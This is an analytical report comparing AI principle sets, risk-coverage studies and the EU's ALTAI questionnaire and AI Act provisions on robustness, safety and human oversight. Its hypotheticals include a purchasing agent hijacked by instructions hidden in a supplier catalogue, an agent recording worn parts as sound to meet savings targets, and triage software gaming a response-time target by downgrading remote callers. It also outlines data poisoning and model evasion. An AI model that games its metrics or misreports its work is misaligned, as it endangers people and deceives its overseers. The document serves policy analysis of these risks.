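| NIST framework 1.0, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia, 2019 | Elsewhere | No | Elsewhere | No | Implied | Yes |
| UK, 2023 | Implied | Implied | No | No | No | No |
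| Japan, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Elsewhere | No | No | No |
| Singapore, 2020 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| China, 2019 | Implied | Implied | Elsewhere | No | Implied | No |
| India, 2021 | Implied | No | No | No | No | No |

Fallback is the rarest entry in the table, although it takes few resources to provide and often determines whether a failure hurts anyone. A "yes" can rest on a single phrase, so it means only that the drafters thought of a topic; they may not have developed it. Singapore's row is empty more because of how its framework is organised than because of any lack of interest in safety.

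### Two studies that disagree

*The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)* (Probasco and Curlee, 2023) is the most detailed comparison of national wording. Probasco and Curlee, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, named it after a film character who tells a colleague that a word doesn't mean what he thinks it means. They looked for countries that belonged to NATO, the Quad or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, ranked among the top 15 for AI investment, and had high-level AI documents with defined terms. Nine countries qualified, and they chose Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States for geographic diversity.

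For each country, Probasco and Curlee selected documents that gave guidance on developing or using AI and discussed ethical terms in some depth, taking them from the highest available authority. They then labelled and grouped the terms over several readings. The collection was uneven: Australia's voluntary principles, a Canadian directive that binds government departments, two voluntary Japanese texts, British guidance on data protection law, and a US executive order with a memo for regulators. Probasco and Curlee call the comparison "admittedly imperfect".

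Accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency appeared consistently, but safety and robustness did not. Only the United States and Australia treated safety as a separate term. The American memo linked it to security vulnerabilities and malicious use, while Australia linked it to reliability and intended purpose. The documents mentioned robustness only in passing, if at all. Probasco and Curlee suspected that officials regard robustness as a technical matter, and suggested giving it more prominence because AI systems are often brittle.

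All five countries approached security through risk management, but only Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States had guidance on preparing for an attack or breach, and that guidance varied. The British passage covers unlawful processing and accidental loss of data, so a pool camera system could comply by protecting its files and still be tricked by the prankster's recording. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States listed accuracy as a principle, while Japan treated it as something to measure and Canada mentioned it briefly. Probasco and Curlee wanted clearer expectations for accuracy because some systems already in use had proved about as accurate as a coin toss.

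Australia, Canada and Japan provided for human intervention, and Canada was the most specific. Its directive sorts automated decisions into four levels by how lasting and reversible their effects are, and requires that people be able to intervene in decisions at the top two levels.

Probasco and Curlee did not consider these differences serious disagreements. They expected trouble later, when countries wrote detailed rules based on the principles and companies had to comply with several versions at once.

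Their findings on safety and robustness depend a good deal on which documents they picked. For Britain they used the data protection regulator's guidance and mentioned the white paper, which has both words in a heading, only in an endnote. For the United States they left out the AI Bill of Rights, whose first principle is "safe and effective systems", and used the NIST framework for definitions without counting it as national guidance. Japan's Social Principles acknowledge that AI handles deliberate attacks badly, but Japan is not among the three countries that prepare for attack, presumably because that acknowledgement did not count as guidance.

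The documents have also changed. Three were revised or supplemented while Probasco and Curlee were still working. Since then, Australia has directed businesses to its 2025 guidance, Japan has merged its 2022 governance guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business, and Canada has amended its directive again. Donald Trump's 2020 executive order outlasted the Biden administration.

A review from the same year gives nearly the opposite impression. In *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, Baker and Xiang (2023) credited the frameworks of all eight governments and political bodies they reviewed with both robustness and safety. But only four, those of the United States, the EU, Japan and Saudi Arabia, named robustness. The other four, including Britain's and Australia's, named reliability, which Baker and Xiang counted as robustness. Company frameworks were less uniform. Samsung's contained neither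 robustness nor reliability, and IBM's and Amazon's did not include safety.

Robustness is therefore universal among governments or barely present, depending on the documents and on whether reliability counts.

### Working as intended and still doing harm

Baker and Xiang also noticed that issuers often group safety with robustness or reliability, as India, the EU, Saudi Arabia, Meta and Microsoft do. Baker and Xiang object that a model "could be robust without being safe if it is designed to do harm", and they keep safety separate in their own list.

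For many failures, it doesn't matter that robustness and safety share a heading. A pool camera that can be blinded by glare is neither robust nor safe, and a buyer could complain under almost any of the clauses, but the wording starts to matter when nothing has failed.

The main sentence of Australia's principle requires a system to operate "in accordance with [its] intended purpose", which doesn't cover misuse. Suppose a company sells software that imitates a person's voice from a ten-second recording. It is accurate, copes with background noise and has never crashed. A fraudster uses it to phone a retired teacher in her daughter's voice and ask for bail money. The software has still operated as the sentence requires. The supplier could add that its purpose was to help film studios and that its terms of use forbid fraud, which would make the call a misuse. The Australian set does cover abuse,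 but under privacy protection and security, where someone checking the product's safety might not look.

The OECD text covers the case more directly. Fraud is a foreseeable misuse of voice imitation, so principle 1.4 applies if losing one's savings counts as an unreasonable safety or security risk. Principle 1.2 applies in any case, and under it the supplier should have safeguards, such as requiring the person whose voice it copies to read a randomly chosen sentence aloud first. The EU guidelines would support a similar conclusion, since they have a passage on abuse by malicious actors. The American memo that Probasco and Curlee examined treats malicious use as part of safety, so the same phone call is a safety problem under that memo but arguably not under the safety heading of the Australian principles.

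A harmful purpose is harder to catch than misuse. If a government orders software to identify people at peaceful protests so that the police can arrest them at home, accuracy, fallback plans and resistance to attack would all make the software more effective and therefore more harmful. The European Commission's summary of the robustness requirement concerns "unintentional harm", but this harm is intended. A critic would have to base an objection on the human rights principles that most of the sets contain, or on the EU group's insistence that trustworthy AI be lawful and ethical as well as robust.

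Referring to a system's "intended purpose" also assumes that it has one, which is easier to show for a drowning alarm than for a general-purpose model. The developer of such a model can describe its purpose so broadly that nearly any output fits, or so narrowly that nearly every accident counts as misuse by someone else.

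## Which risks the sets cover and which they leave out

A principle describes a property people want an AI system to have, and a risk is a way the system could cause harm. To match the two, one asks which harms would become less likely if everyone followed the principle. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) does this for Australia's eight principles. Fairness should reduce the unfair treatment of people and groups, reliability and safety should reduce system failures and accidents, and contestability should reduce the risk that people harmed by an AI decision cannot challenge it.

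Xia and colleagues then used the eight principles to compare 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk, collected from governments, companies and non-profit organisations in November 2022. Eleven of the frameworks stated the principles behind them. All eleven covered wellbeing and human-centred values, and ten covered reliability and safety, but only five covered contestability. Only two of the 16 addressed risks that remain after a safeguard is in place or that the safeguard itself creates.

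Comparing a framework with the eight principles can show that it leaves one of them out, but not that all eight leave out a risk, because some of the risks are just principles in negative form. Accountability, for example, should reduce risks related to "lack of accountability". Finding a risk that all eight miss requires a list of risks that wasn't derived from the principles.

### A list of 24 risks

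The MIT AI Risk Repository lists 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts most of them into 24 categories, or "subdomains", according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud and environmental harm each have a category. The list can miss a risk that none of the 74 frameworks mentioned.

Failures that a principle set might put under one safety heading fall into several MIT categories. Suppose a ferry company has an AI agent that buys spare parts. A supplier changes the layout of its catalogue and the agent orders the wrong bolts, which is "lack of capability or robustness". Another supplier hides instructions in its catalogue that make the agent buy from nobody else, which is a security vulnerability. The company rates the agent on savings, and the agent starts recording worn parts as sound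 to avoid replacing them. That is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", often called misalignment. The agents of five ferry companies react to one another's orders and buy up every propeller shaft on the market within minutes. This multi-agent risk can arise even if each agent does what its owner wants.

The table lists the risk that Xia and colleagues assign to each Australian principle. The right-hand column adds the MIT categories with the closest definitions, a comparison neither team made.

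| Australian principle | Risk it should reduce | Closest MIT categories |
|---|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | Harm to people, society or the environment | Environmental harm; inequality and worse jobs |
| Human-centred values | Violations of rights and dignity | Loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Fairness | Unfair treatment | Discrimination; unequal performance across groups |
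| Privacy protection and security | Data breaches and misuse | Compromise of privacy; system security vulnerabilities |
| Reliability and safety | System failures and accidents | Lack of capability or robustness |
| Transparency and explainability | Lack of understanding or trust | Lack of transparency or interpretability |
| Contestability | No recourse for those affected | None |
| Accountability | Nobody answers for harm | Governance failure, in part |

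The right-hand column doesn't include misalignment, dangerous capabilities, multi-agent risks, "competitive dynamics" (developers or states racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety), or the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI. A generous reader could still find some of these risks in the principles. Australia asks that systems operate in accordance with their intended purpose, and an agent that falsifies inspection records doesn't. But the run on propeller shafts wouldn't violate this principle, since each agent was buying parts for its owner, as intended. Anyone scoring documents for coverage has to decide how much implied coverage to count.

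### Scoring documents with a language model

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) announced the pilot of the largest scoring project in October 2025. MIT researchers ran it with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Probasco and Curlee compared national wording. The documents came from AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts directly about AI. CSET reports that the team chose a classifier by comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents. The total had passed 1,000 by April 2026, when CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an update.

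The model gives every document a score from 1 to 3 for each of the 24 risks. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, set out the scale:

- **1, no coverage:** the document doesn't mention the risk.
- **2, minimal coverage:** the document mentions the risk in a few sentences at most and describes no specific measures against it.
- **3, good coverage:** the document describes measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more.

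Most of the national clauses on safety and robustness would probably earn a 2, because they state an aim without a procedure.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, warns that the model tends to mark a risk as covered wherever a document uses governance-related language. The problem is worst for "governance failure", a category for rules and oversight that don't keep up with AI. A document that merely sets up an oversight board should not count, but the model often counts it. In a note on an earlier dashboard, the *AI Governance Map*, the initiative told readers to disregard this category's high ranking for that reason.

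Six documents are also too few to test the model on rare risks. The model found mentions of multi-agent risks in only about one in 76 US federal documents, so the six probably contained no examples. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation is still under way. Since the known error inflates coverage, the low counts are probably more trustworthy than the high ones.

### Breadth and depth in 684 federal documents

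Hung and colleagues selected the 684 US federal documents in the archive whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For each risk, they calculated breadth, the share of all documents that mention the risk, and depth, the share of those mentions that amount to good coverage. Lack of capability or robustness appears in 261 documents, a breadth of 38.2%. Of those, 71 give it good coverage, a depth of 27.2%. These 71 documents make up 10.4% of all 684.

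| Risk | Mentions | Breadth | Good coverage | Depth | Good coverage, share of all 684 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System security vulnerabilities | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% | 10.7% |
| Governance failure (unreliable) | 267 | 39.0% | 107 | 40.1% | 15.6% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% | 10.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% | 6.0% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 23.8% | 72 | 44.2% | 10.5% |
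| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% | 5.8% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% | 5.4% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% | 1.5% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% | 0.1% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | – | 0% |

Robustness and security are among the most common topics, but most documents only name them. Of the 261 documents that mention robustness, 190 describe no specific measure. Transparency comes up half as often as security, but nearly the same number of documents discuss it in detail.

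Misalignment has about the same depth as robustness, meaning that documents that mention it are about as likely to propose something definite, but only 38 documents mention it. If the model misclassified two of those 38, the depth figure would change by about five percentage points. The 11.1% for multi-agent risks comes from a single document.

These figures are only indirect evidence about principle sets, because most of the 684 documents are laws or proposals for laws, all from one country. Some are very narrow, such as a section of a flood-monitoring act that sets up a hydrology fellowship and lists AI as a possible research topic. That section counts as much as a major executive order, though its drafters had no reason to discuss misaligned AI. A principle set is supposed to apply to AI in general, so it means more when one leaves out misaligned AI.

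Many of the texts are also not in force. A summary of the April 2026 update by learnbydoingwithsteven, in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, reports that 44% of the texts written as binding law in the whole archive were in force, 43% were defunct and 12% were still proposals. Hung and colleagues therefore describe their results as measuring "documentary attention", not how well the government controls a risk.

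The federal documents also differ from the principle sets in their priorities. Fairness was among the three most common topics in the guidelines Hagendorff reviewed, ahead of safety. In the federal documents, security comes up almost four times as often as discrimination.

### The disagreement about alignment

In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a post on an online forum, Franklin (2026) chose a smaller and more varied collection of 21 prominent instruments, including the EU's AI Act, the NIST framework, the Bletchley Declaration (a 2023 statement by governments on AI safety) and several companies' safety frameworks. Franklin scored each instrument on 29 risks: 0 for no mention, 1 for a mention without operative provisions, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions with enforcement. Franklin scored what each text mandates and gave little credit for what it implies.

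The 609 scores averaged 0.64 out of 3. When Franklin grouped the risks into eight categories, 58% of the resulting scores were 0 and another 30% were 1. A voluntary set of principles can hardly earn a 3 on this scale, so the average is low partly because many of the instruments are voluntary.

Franklin, like Hung and colleagues, finds that economic and social risks get little attention. Franklin's lowest category is economic and systemic risk, at 0.30. In the federal documents, only 16 texts mention the devaluation of human work and creativity, and none gives it good coverage.

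The two studies seem to disagree completely on alignment, mostly because they read different documents. "Alignment and control" is Franklin's best-covered category, at 1.04, while misalignment is near the bottom of the federal list. Franklin picked instruments partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI, and the safety frameworks of companies that build such systems scored highest. Hung and colleagues included every federal document in the archive from their period, even the one on the hydrology fellowship. The categories also have different boundaries. Franklin's covers several risks related to control, whereas MIT has separate categories for AI that pursues its own goals and for dangerous capabilities.

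The two studies therefore differ mainly in where they rank misalignment. A score of 1.04 is barely above a mention, and Franklin lists monitoring for deceptive alignment (a system that only pretends to share its developers' goals) among eleven risks with almost no coverage anywhere. Neither study shows that governments have detailed rules on misalignment.

Franklin's figures also need more caution, because one person did the scoring and at least one result is inconsistent. Franklin gives Anthropic's safety framework an average of 2.3 for alignment and control, but also writes that no company document scored a 3 on any risk, which would mean no company's average could exceed 2. Franklin published the excerpts and reasoning behind the scores, so readers can check them, but alignment's ranking depends partly on these company scores.

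### Counting rules by principle

In *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*, Fritz and Giardini (2024) started from rules instead of principles. They read 11 sets of AI rules from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States paragraph by paragraph and matched each requirement to an OECD principle, as they did in their study of the 2024 revision.

About 20% of the requirements across the jurisdictions fell under the safety principle. Accountability made up more than 40% in the EU's AI Act and more than 30% in the United States. China devoted more than 30% to fairness, a larger share than any other jurisdiction. Inclusive growth had the smallest share, peaking at slightly over 10% in the United States.

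This method is good at comparing priorities, but it can't detect a missing risk. It sorts every requirement under one of the five principles, so a risk that no requirement addresses doesn't appear in the results. The percentages also don't show how many requirements a law has. A law with one safety requirement out of five gets the same 20% as a law with twenty out of a hundred.

Fritz and Giardini's figures are compatible with the low figures from Franklin and from Hung and colleagues, because a government can devote a fifth of its rules to safety and still have none that cover what happens when five purchasing agents react to one another.

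### Which omissions matter

A set might reasonably leave out a minor risk. To find out which risks are major, the MIT team (Saeri and colleagues) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate how much harm each of the 24 risks would do by 2030. The team used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can change their minds.

They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. They put the chance that dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophe at 21.5% if companies and governments added no new safeguards. The figure was 18% for power centralisation and about 17% for misalignment. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the misalignment figure fell to 9%. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths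 or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

These estimates are opinions, and they depend on how a catastrophe is defined. Most people would consider a million deaths worse than a financial loss of $100 billion. Forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The survey is more useful for comparing risks than for predicting catastrophes. The experts rated power centralisation among the most severe risks, but only one of the 684 federal documents covers it well.

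Hung and colleagues used the same survey to compare industries. The experts rated each industry's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5. Hung and colleagues converted each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the industry. For example, finance was rated 5 for fraud, which converts to 1, and 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the difference is 0.8. They combined the differences for all 24 risks into one mismatch figure per industry, using an average that gives extra weight to large differences. A second version also took depth into account. Finance and health care had the largest mismatches.

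Only the order of the industries means much, because a vulnerability rating and a share of documents are different kinds of quantity, as Hung and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the differences are also positive by construction, because experts rated most industries as fairly vulnerable while most documents concern only a few industries. No document mentions AI welfare, which adds to every industry's score, so Hung and colleagues also ran the comparison without it.

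Companies leave out many of the same risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) checked public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies against the 24 risks. A language model did the first classification, and people reviewed every result. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among those that develop general-purpose models, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Some leading developers were not publicly listed when the team drew its sample, so the 15% doesn't include them.

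The companies and the federal documents differ on two risks. Companies often acknowledged the devaluation of human creativity, which the federal documents barely mention. More than a third of the federal documents mention competitive dynamics, but almost no company acknowledged them. Companies have an obvious reason not to write that competition might make them release unsafe products, so their public silence doesn't prove that they ignore the problem internally.

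### When thin coverage is not a gap

A risk missing from AI documents may still be covered by other laws. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and a ferry operator has to keep its ships seaworthy whether a person or an AI system orders the parts. AGORA mostly leaves out such general laws. Hung and colleagues point out that finance and health care, the two industries with the largest mismatches, are already among the most heavily regulated. Banks may therefore need fewer rules written specifically for AI.

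Different documents can also cover different risks. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion in which policy experts and officials broadly agreed that the large number of AI texts is not a problem in itself. Some argued that reconciling overlapping texts takes effort organisations could have put into better practices, and that small organisations suffer most. If every set covered all 24 risks, there would be more overlap.

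Short texts also stay applicable for longer. Some of the federal measures took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, one of them 664 days, while OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 less than 100 days apart. A 2019 rule on how to test image classifiers would not help with an AI purchasing agent, a product that hardly existed then, but Australia's phrase about intended purpose, also from 2019, still applies to it.

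General law fills some of these gaps better than others. It works best when there is a victim, a culprit and an established offence, as with fraud, discrimination or a data breach. It works less well for multi-agent risks. If five companies' agents buy up all the propeller shafts on the market, a ferry may be stuck in port for months, but competition law usually requires an agreement between companies, and here there is none. Misalignment falls in between. The ferry company would be liable for an accident caused by a worn part, but that liability doesn't require the agent's developer to check for misalignment before selling the agent.

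*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines provisions relevant to general-purpose models in 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a developer of the most advanced models. Four out of five of the public bodies involved had mandates older than such models, so governments rely heavily on existing institutions. But those institutions mostly regulate the organisations that use AI, such as banks and online platforms. Prohibitions covered uses of a system almost four times as often as its capabilities, so enforcement usually has to wait for harm. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

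The argument for short texts has a similar limit. Hung and colleagues accept that open-ended wording keeps a document relevant, but warn that it can leave nobody responsible when no more detailed text supplements it. The hospital, the bank and the ferry company can all follow a one-sentence principle on robustness if a standard or regulator specifies what to test. Otherwise, each has to decide which failures to look for, and the ferry company may well test its agent on new catalogues but never check whether the parts it records as sound are sound.

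## How the EU turned its guidelines into questions and legal duties

The EU has tried twice to add detail that a one-sentence principle lacks, first with a voluntary questionnaire and then with a law. Standards bodies are now writing technical standards that should explain how to test for what the law requires. Every stage covers technical robustness and safety, the second of the seven requirements in the EU guidelines, but what a supplier has to do about it changes.

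Suppose a company sells software that analyzes emergency calls and ranks them by urgency, so dispatchers know where to send the next ambulance. The software may misjudge a caller with an unfamiliar accent, crash on a busy night, or rank a heart attack below a sprained ankle. Under the guidelines, the software should be accurate and have a fallback plan, but the company has to work out for itself what is good enough.

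### The ALTAI questionnaire

The guidelines of April 2019 included a first list of assessment questions, which the European Commission piloted from 26 June to 1 December that year. The High-Level Expert Group on AI collected feedback through fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies, separate public questionnaires for technical and non-technical people, and an online forum for sharing good practice. Interviews can show which questions confuse people, but they can't show whether answering the questions makes a product safer. The group's final version, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, came out on 17 July 2020.

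The group recommends that a mixed team fill it in, including data scientists, lawyers, managers, purchasing staff and the people who will use the system. For the ambulance software, the team would include dispatchers, who know how callers sound when they panic. The part on robustness and safety has four blocks, with 21 main questions and a dozen follow-ups in total.

The first block covers resilience to attack and security. The team should consider three kinds of attack that are specific to systems that learn from data:

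- **Data poisoning:** the attacker manipulates the training data, for example by relabelling old calls from one district as non-urgent.
- **Model evasion:** the attacker chooses an input that gets the desired result. A caller who has learned which phrases the software associates with heart attacks could use them to get a faster ambulance for a broken wrist.
- **Model inversion:** the attacker works out the model's internal parameters. Security researchers usually call this model extraction, and use "inversion" for reconstructing the training data, which here would be recordings of people in distress.

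Other questions in this block are whether the team has red-teamed the system (deliberately attacked it to find its weaknesses) and how long the supplier will provide security updates.

In the second block, on general safety, the team defines the risks in each use of the system, including the risk of misuse, and how to measure them. It considers fault tolerance, for example through a duplicate system that takes over when the first fails. The duplicate need not use AI, so a dispatch centre could keep its old printed question cards. The team also checks whether it has a way to decide when a change to the system is large enough to require a new safety review.

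The third block is about accuracy. The training data should be up to date and representative of where the system will be used, and the supplier should tell users and the people affected how accurate the system is. The team also considers whether using the system could invalidate its data. If the software sends fewer ambulances to one district, crews will record fewer serious emergencies there, and a version trained on those records may rank the district even lower.

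The fourth block covers reliability, fallback plans and reproducibility. One question is whether there is a procedure for outputs with a low confidence score. If the software's confidence in its ranking of a call is only 40%, for example, it could pass the call straight to a person. Another is whether the team has defined "tested failsafe fallback plans" and procedures to trigger them. To answer yes, a dispatch centre would have to rehearse a night without the software, because a written plan alone has not been tested.

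The last question in the block concerns systems that continue to learn while in use. Such a system might find "novel or unusual methods to score well on its objective function", its developers' measure of success. If the developers reward the ambulance software when crews reach urgent callers within eight minutes, it may learn to rate callers in remote villages as non-urgent so that the long drives don't count against the target. This is a simple form of misalignment, a risk that most of the documents in the previous section leave out. The question applies only to continual learning, but a system can also learn this behaviour during training, before it goes on sale.

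The question about a "stop button" comes under human oversight, which is part of the first of the seven requirements. A company that completes only the robustness section therefore never has to consider whether anyone can switch the system off.

ALTAI also contains no thresholds. The team reports whether it monitors accuracy, but not whether the software misplaces one heart attack in ten or one in a thousand. No number of favourable answers counts as a pass, and organisations can select the questions they consider relevant. No one outside the company checks the answers. One question under accountability is whether independent third parties could audit the system, but a company can answer yes without ever having had an audit. The expert group does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements.

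The group wanted to encourage "thoughtful reflection", and a company that had never thought about data poisoning would learn something from the questionnaire. But a team could discuss poisoning briefly, do nothing about it, and truthfully answer that it had considered the problem.

### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act of 2024 turns much of this material into law, but only for high-risk systems; general-purpose models have separate rules. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an independent safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment, border control and the ranking of emergency calls. The guidelines cover a song recommender, but the Act does not require it to be robust. A supplier that breaks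 the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

Article 9 of the Act requires a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life. The supplier must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These steps matter because a system could meet all the Act's other technical requirements and still be dangerous.

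The article also requires suppliers to test a system before they put it on the market, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. The ambulance company might decide that the software may place at most one heart attack in 500 below the top priority. If tests then show one in 200, the company can't declare that figure good enough. This improves on ALTAI, which didn't require a threshold. But the company still chooses the number, which only has to be appropriate to the system's purpose.

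*Article 14*, on human oversight, contains the legal version of the stop button. The people who oversee a system must be able to interrupt it so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". For the ambulance software, a safe halt would pass waiting calls to dispatchers in order of arrival rather than leave them in a queue that nobody was watching. Overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it.

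Article 14 is weaker than ALTAI on over-reliance. ALTAI includes a question about procedures to prevent users from relying too heavily on a system, while Article 14 only requires the supplier to enable overseers to "remain aware" of that tendency. Awareness may not be enough, because a dispatcher who has agreed with the software 3,000 times in a row may know about the tendency and still not question the next ranking.

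Only some kinds of system need an outside assessment before they are sold. For most uses in Annex III, including handling emergency calls, suppliers assess their own systems, and national authorities can later demand the documentation and order corrections. For many medical devices, an independent body must assess the product before sale.

### Article 15 beside ALTAI

Article 15 is the closest legal counterpart to the guidelines' requirement on robustness and safety. The table compares each part of the article with the nearest ALTAI question.

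| Article 15 | Nearest ALTAI question | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Para. 1: an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | Does the team monitor accuracy? Has it taken measures to keep the system robust and secure? | Sharpened: the system must reach a level, though the article doesn't specify it |
| Para. 2: the Commission encourages benchmarks and ways of measuring | None | New, but a task for the Commission |
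| Para. 3: the instructions for use state the accuracy and how the supplier measured it | Does the team communicate the expected accuracy to users and people affected? | Sharpened for users; people affected dropped |
| Para. 4: the system is "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, in itself or its surroundings | Has the team identified possible faults and threats? | Sharpened: the supplier must take measures, within what is possible |
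| Para. 4: redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, may provide robustness | Is there a duplicate system? Are there tested fallback plans? | Made optional; "tested" dropped |
| Para. 4: systems that continue to learn don't feed biased outputs back into their own inputs | Could operation invalidate the training data? Could the system find unusual ways to score well? | Sharpened on feedback; unusual methods dropped |
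| Para. 5: the system resists outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance | How exposed is the system to attack? Has the team red-teamed it? | Sharpened as a result; red-teaming dropped |
| Para. 5: measures against poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws | Has the team considered poisoning, evasion and inversion? | Sharpened and extended, but only "where appropriate" |

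The main gain is that suppliers have to act. Under ALTAI, the ambulance company could consider data poisoning and do nothing more, whereas Article 15 requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to it, unless the company can argue that they would not be appropriate. Article 15 also lists more attacks, including the poisoning of pre-trained components, which matters because many companies now build products on models trained by others. If the company started from a freely available speech recognition model, it would have to consider whether an attacker had tampered with it.

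The rule on accuracy is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether the instructions for use contain a figure. The figure helps the dispatch centre that buys the software, but the caller never sees the instructions. Under ALTAI, the caller would also have been informed.

The AI Act is weaker than ALTAI on fallback plans. ALTAI has a direct question about tested plans, but under Article 15 a backup is only one way a supplier "may" achieve robustness. A supplier could rely instead on software that hardly ever fails. The testing duty in Article 9 and the safe halt in Article 14 make it harder to sell a system with no plan for failure, but neither requires the night-time rehearsal. Article 15 also has no rule on low-confidence outputs. The closest provision is Article 14's requirement on interpreting output correctly, which a supplier could meet by displaying the confidence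 score and leaving the dispatcher to decide what to do.

The AI Act also has no direct equivalent of ALTAI's question about unusual ways to score well. Article 15 covers feedback loops, such as when a district gets fewer ambulances and therefore produces fewer records of emergencies. It doesn't mention systems that game their targets, such as one that marks remote callers as non-urgent. A careful supplier would include this problem in its Article 9 risk assessment because unanswered calls endanger health, but it would have to think of the problem without ALTAI's question to prompt it.

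Several of the duties depend on words such as "appropriate" and "as possible". The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises the legal text by stating that high-risk systems "should be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults". This summary leaves out the legal text's "as possible", which makes the duty seem stricter than it is. The Commission notes that the summary is not legally binding.

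### Harmonised standards and their delay

EU product law normally leaves this kind of detail to harmonised standards. Since 1985, legislators have set "essential requirements" and private standards organisations have written the technical specifications. For AI, the Commission gave the job to CEN and CENELEC, two European associations of national standards bodies. They had set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021.

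When a standard is ready, the Commission checks it and can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, if a company follows the standard, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, a rule known as the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* applies this rule to Articles 9 to 15. A company that chooses another method has to show that the method is good enough.

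Some EU product laws also let manufacturers assess their own products, instead of using an outside assessor, if they follow harmonised standards. When such a product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also followed harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, for all the Act's technical requirements.

Most of these standards don't exist yet. The Commission asked in May 2023 for them to be ready by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. The Commission revised its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

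The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard specifies a quality management system, meaning the procedures a company uses to control its own work. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The ambulance company can use it to decide who signs off a test, but not how accurate the software must be. The remaining standards, including those for Article 15, were still in development when the Parliament updated its briefing a week after that citation.

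### The new dates

The duties in Articles 9, 14 and 15 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, although the standards were not ready. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) came into force and postponed the duties. This law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. According to its preamble, the main reasons for the delay were that neither the standards nor the national authorities that would supervise the rules were ready on time.

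| High-risk system | Example | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Ranking of emergency calls | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law (Annex I) | Many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | Call-ranking software already in use | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The new dates are fixed, so they will apply even if the standards are late again. The preamble only urges the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time.

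Suppliers also gain by selling early. If the ambulance company puts its software on the market in November 2027, the rules for high-risk systems won't apply until the company significantly changes the software's design. Until then, it can keep selling new copies. Many dispatch centres are public bodies, though, and software intended for them would have to comply by August 2030. That deadline doesn't cover private employers, which could use an old recruitment system indefinitely.

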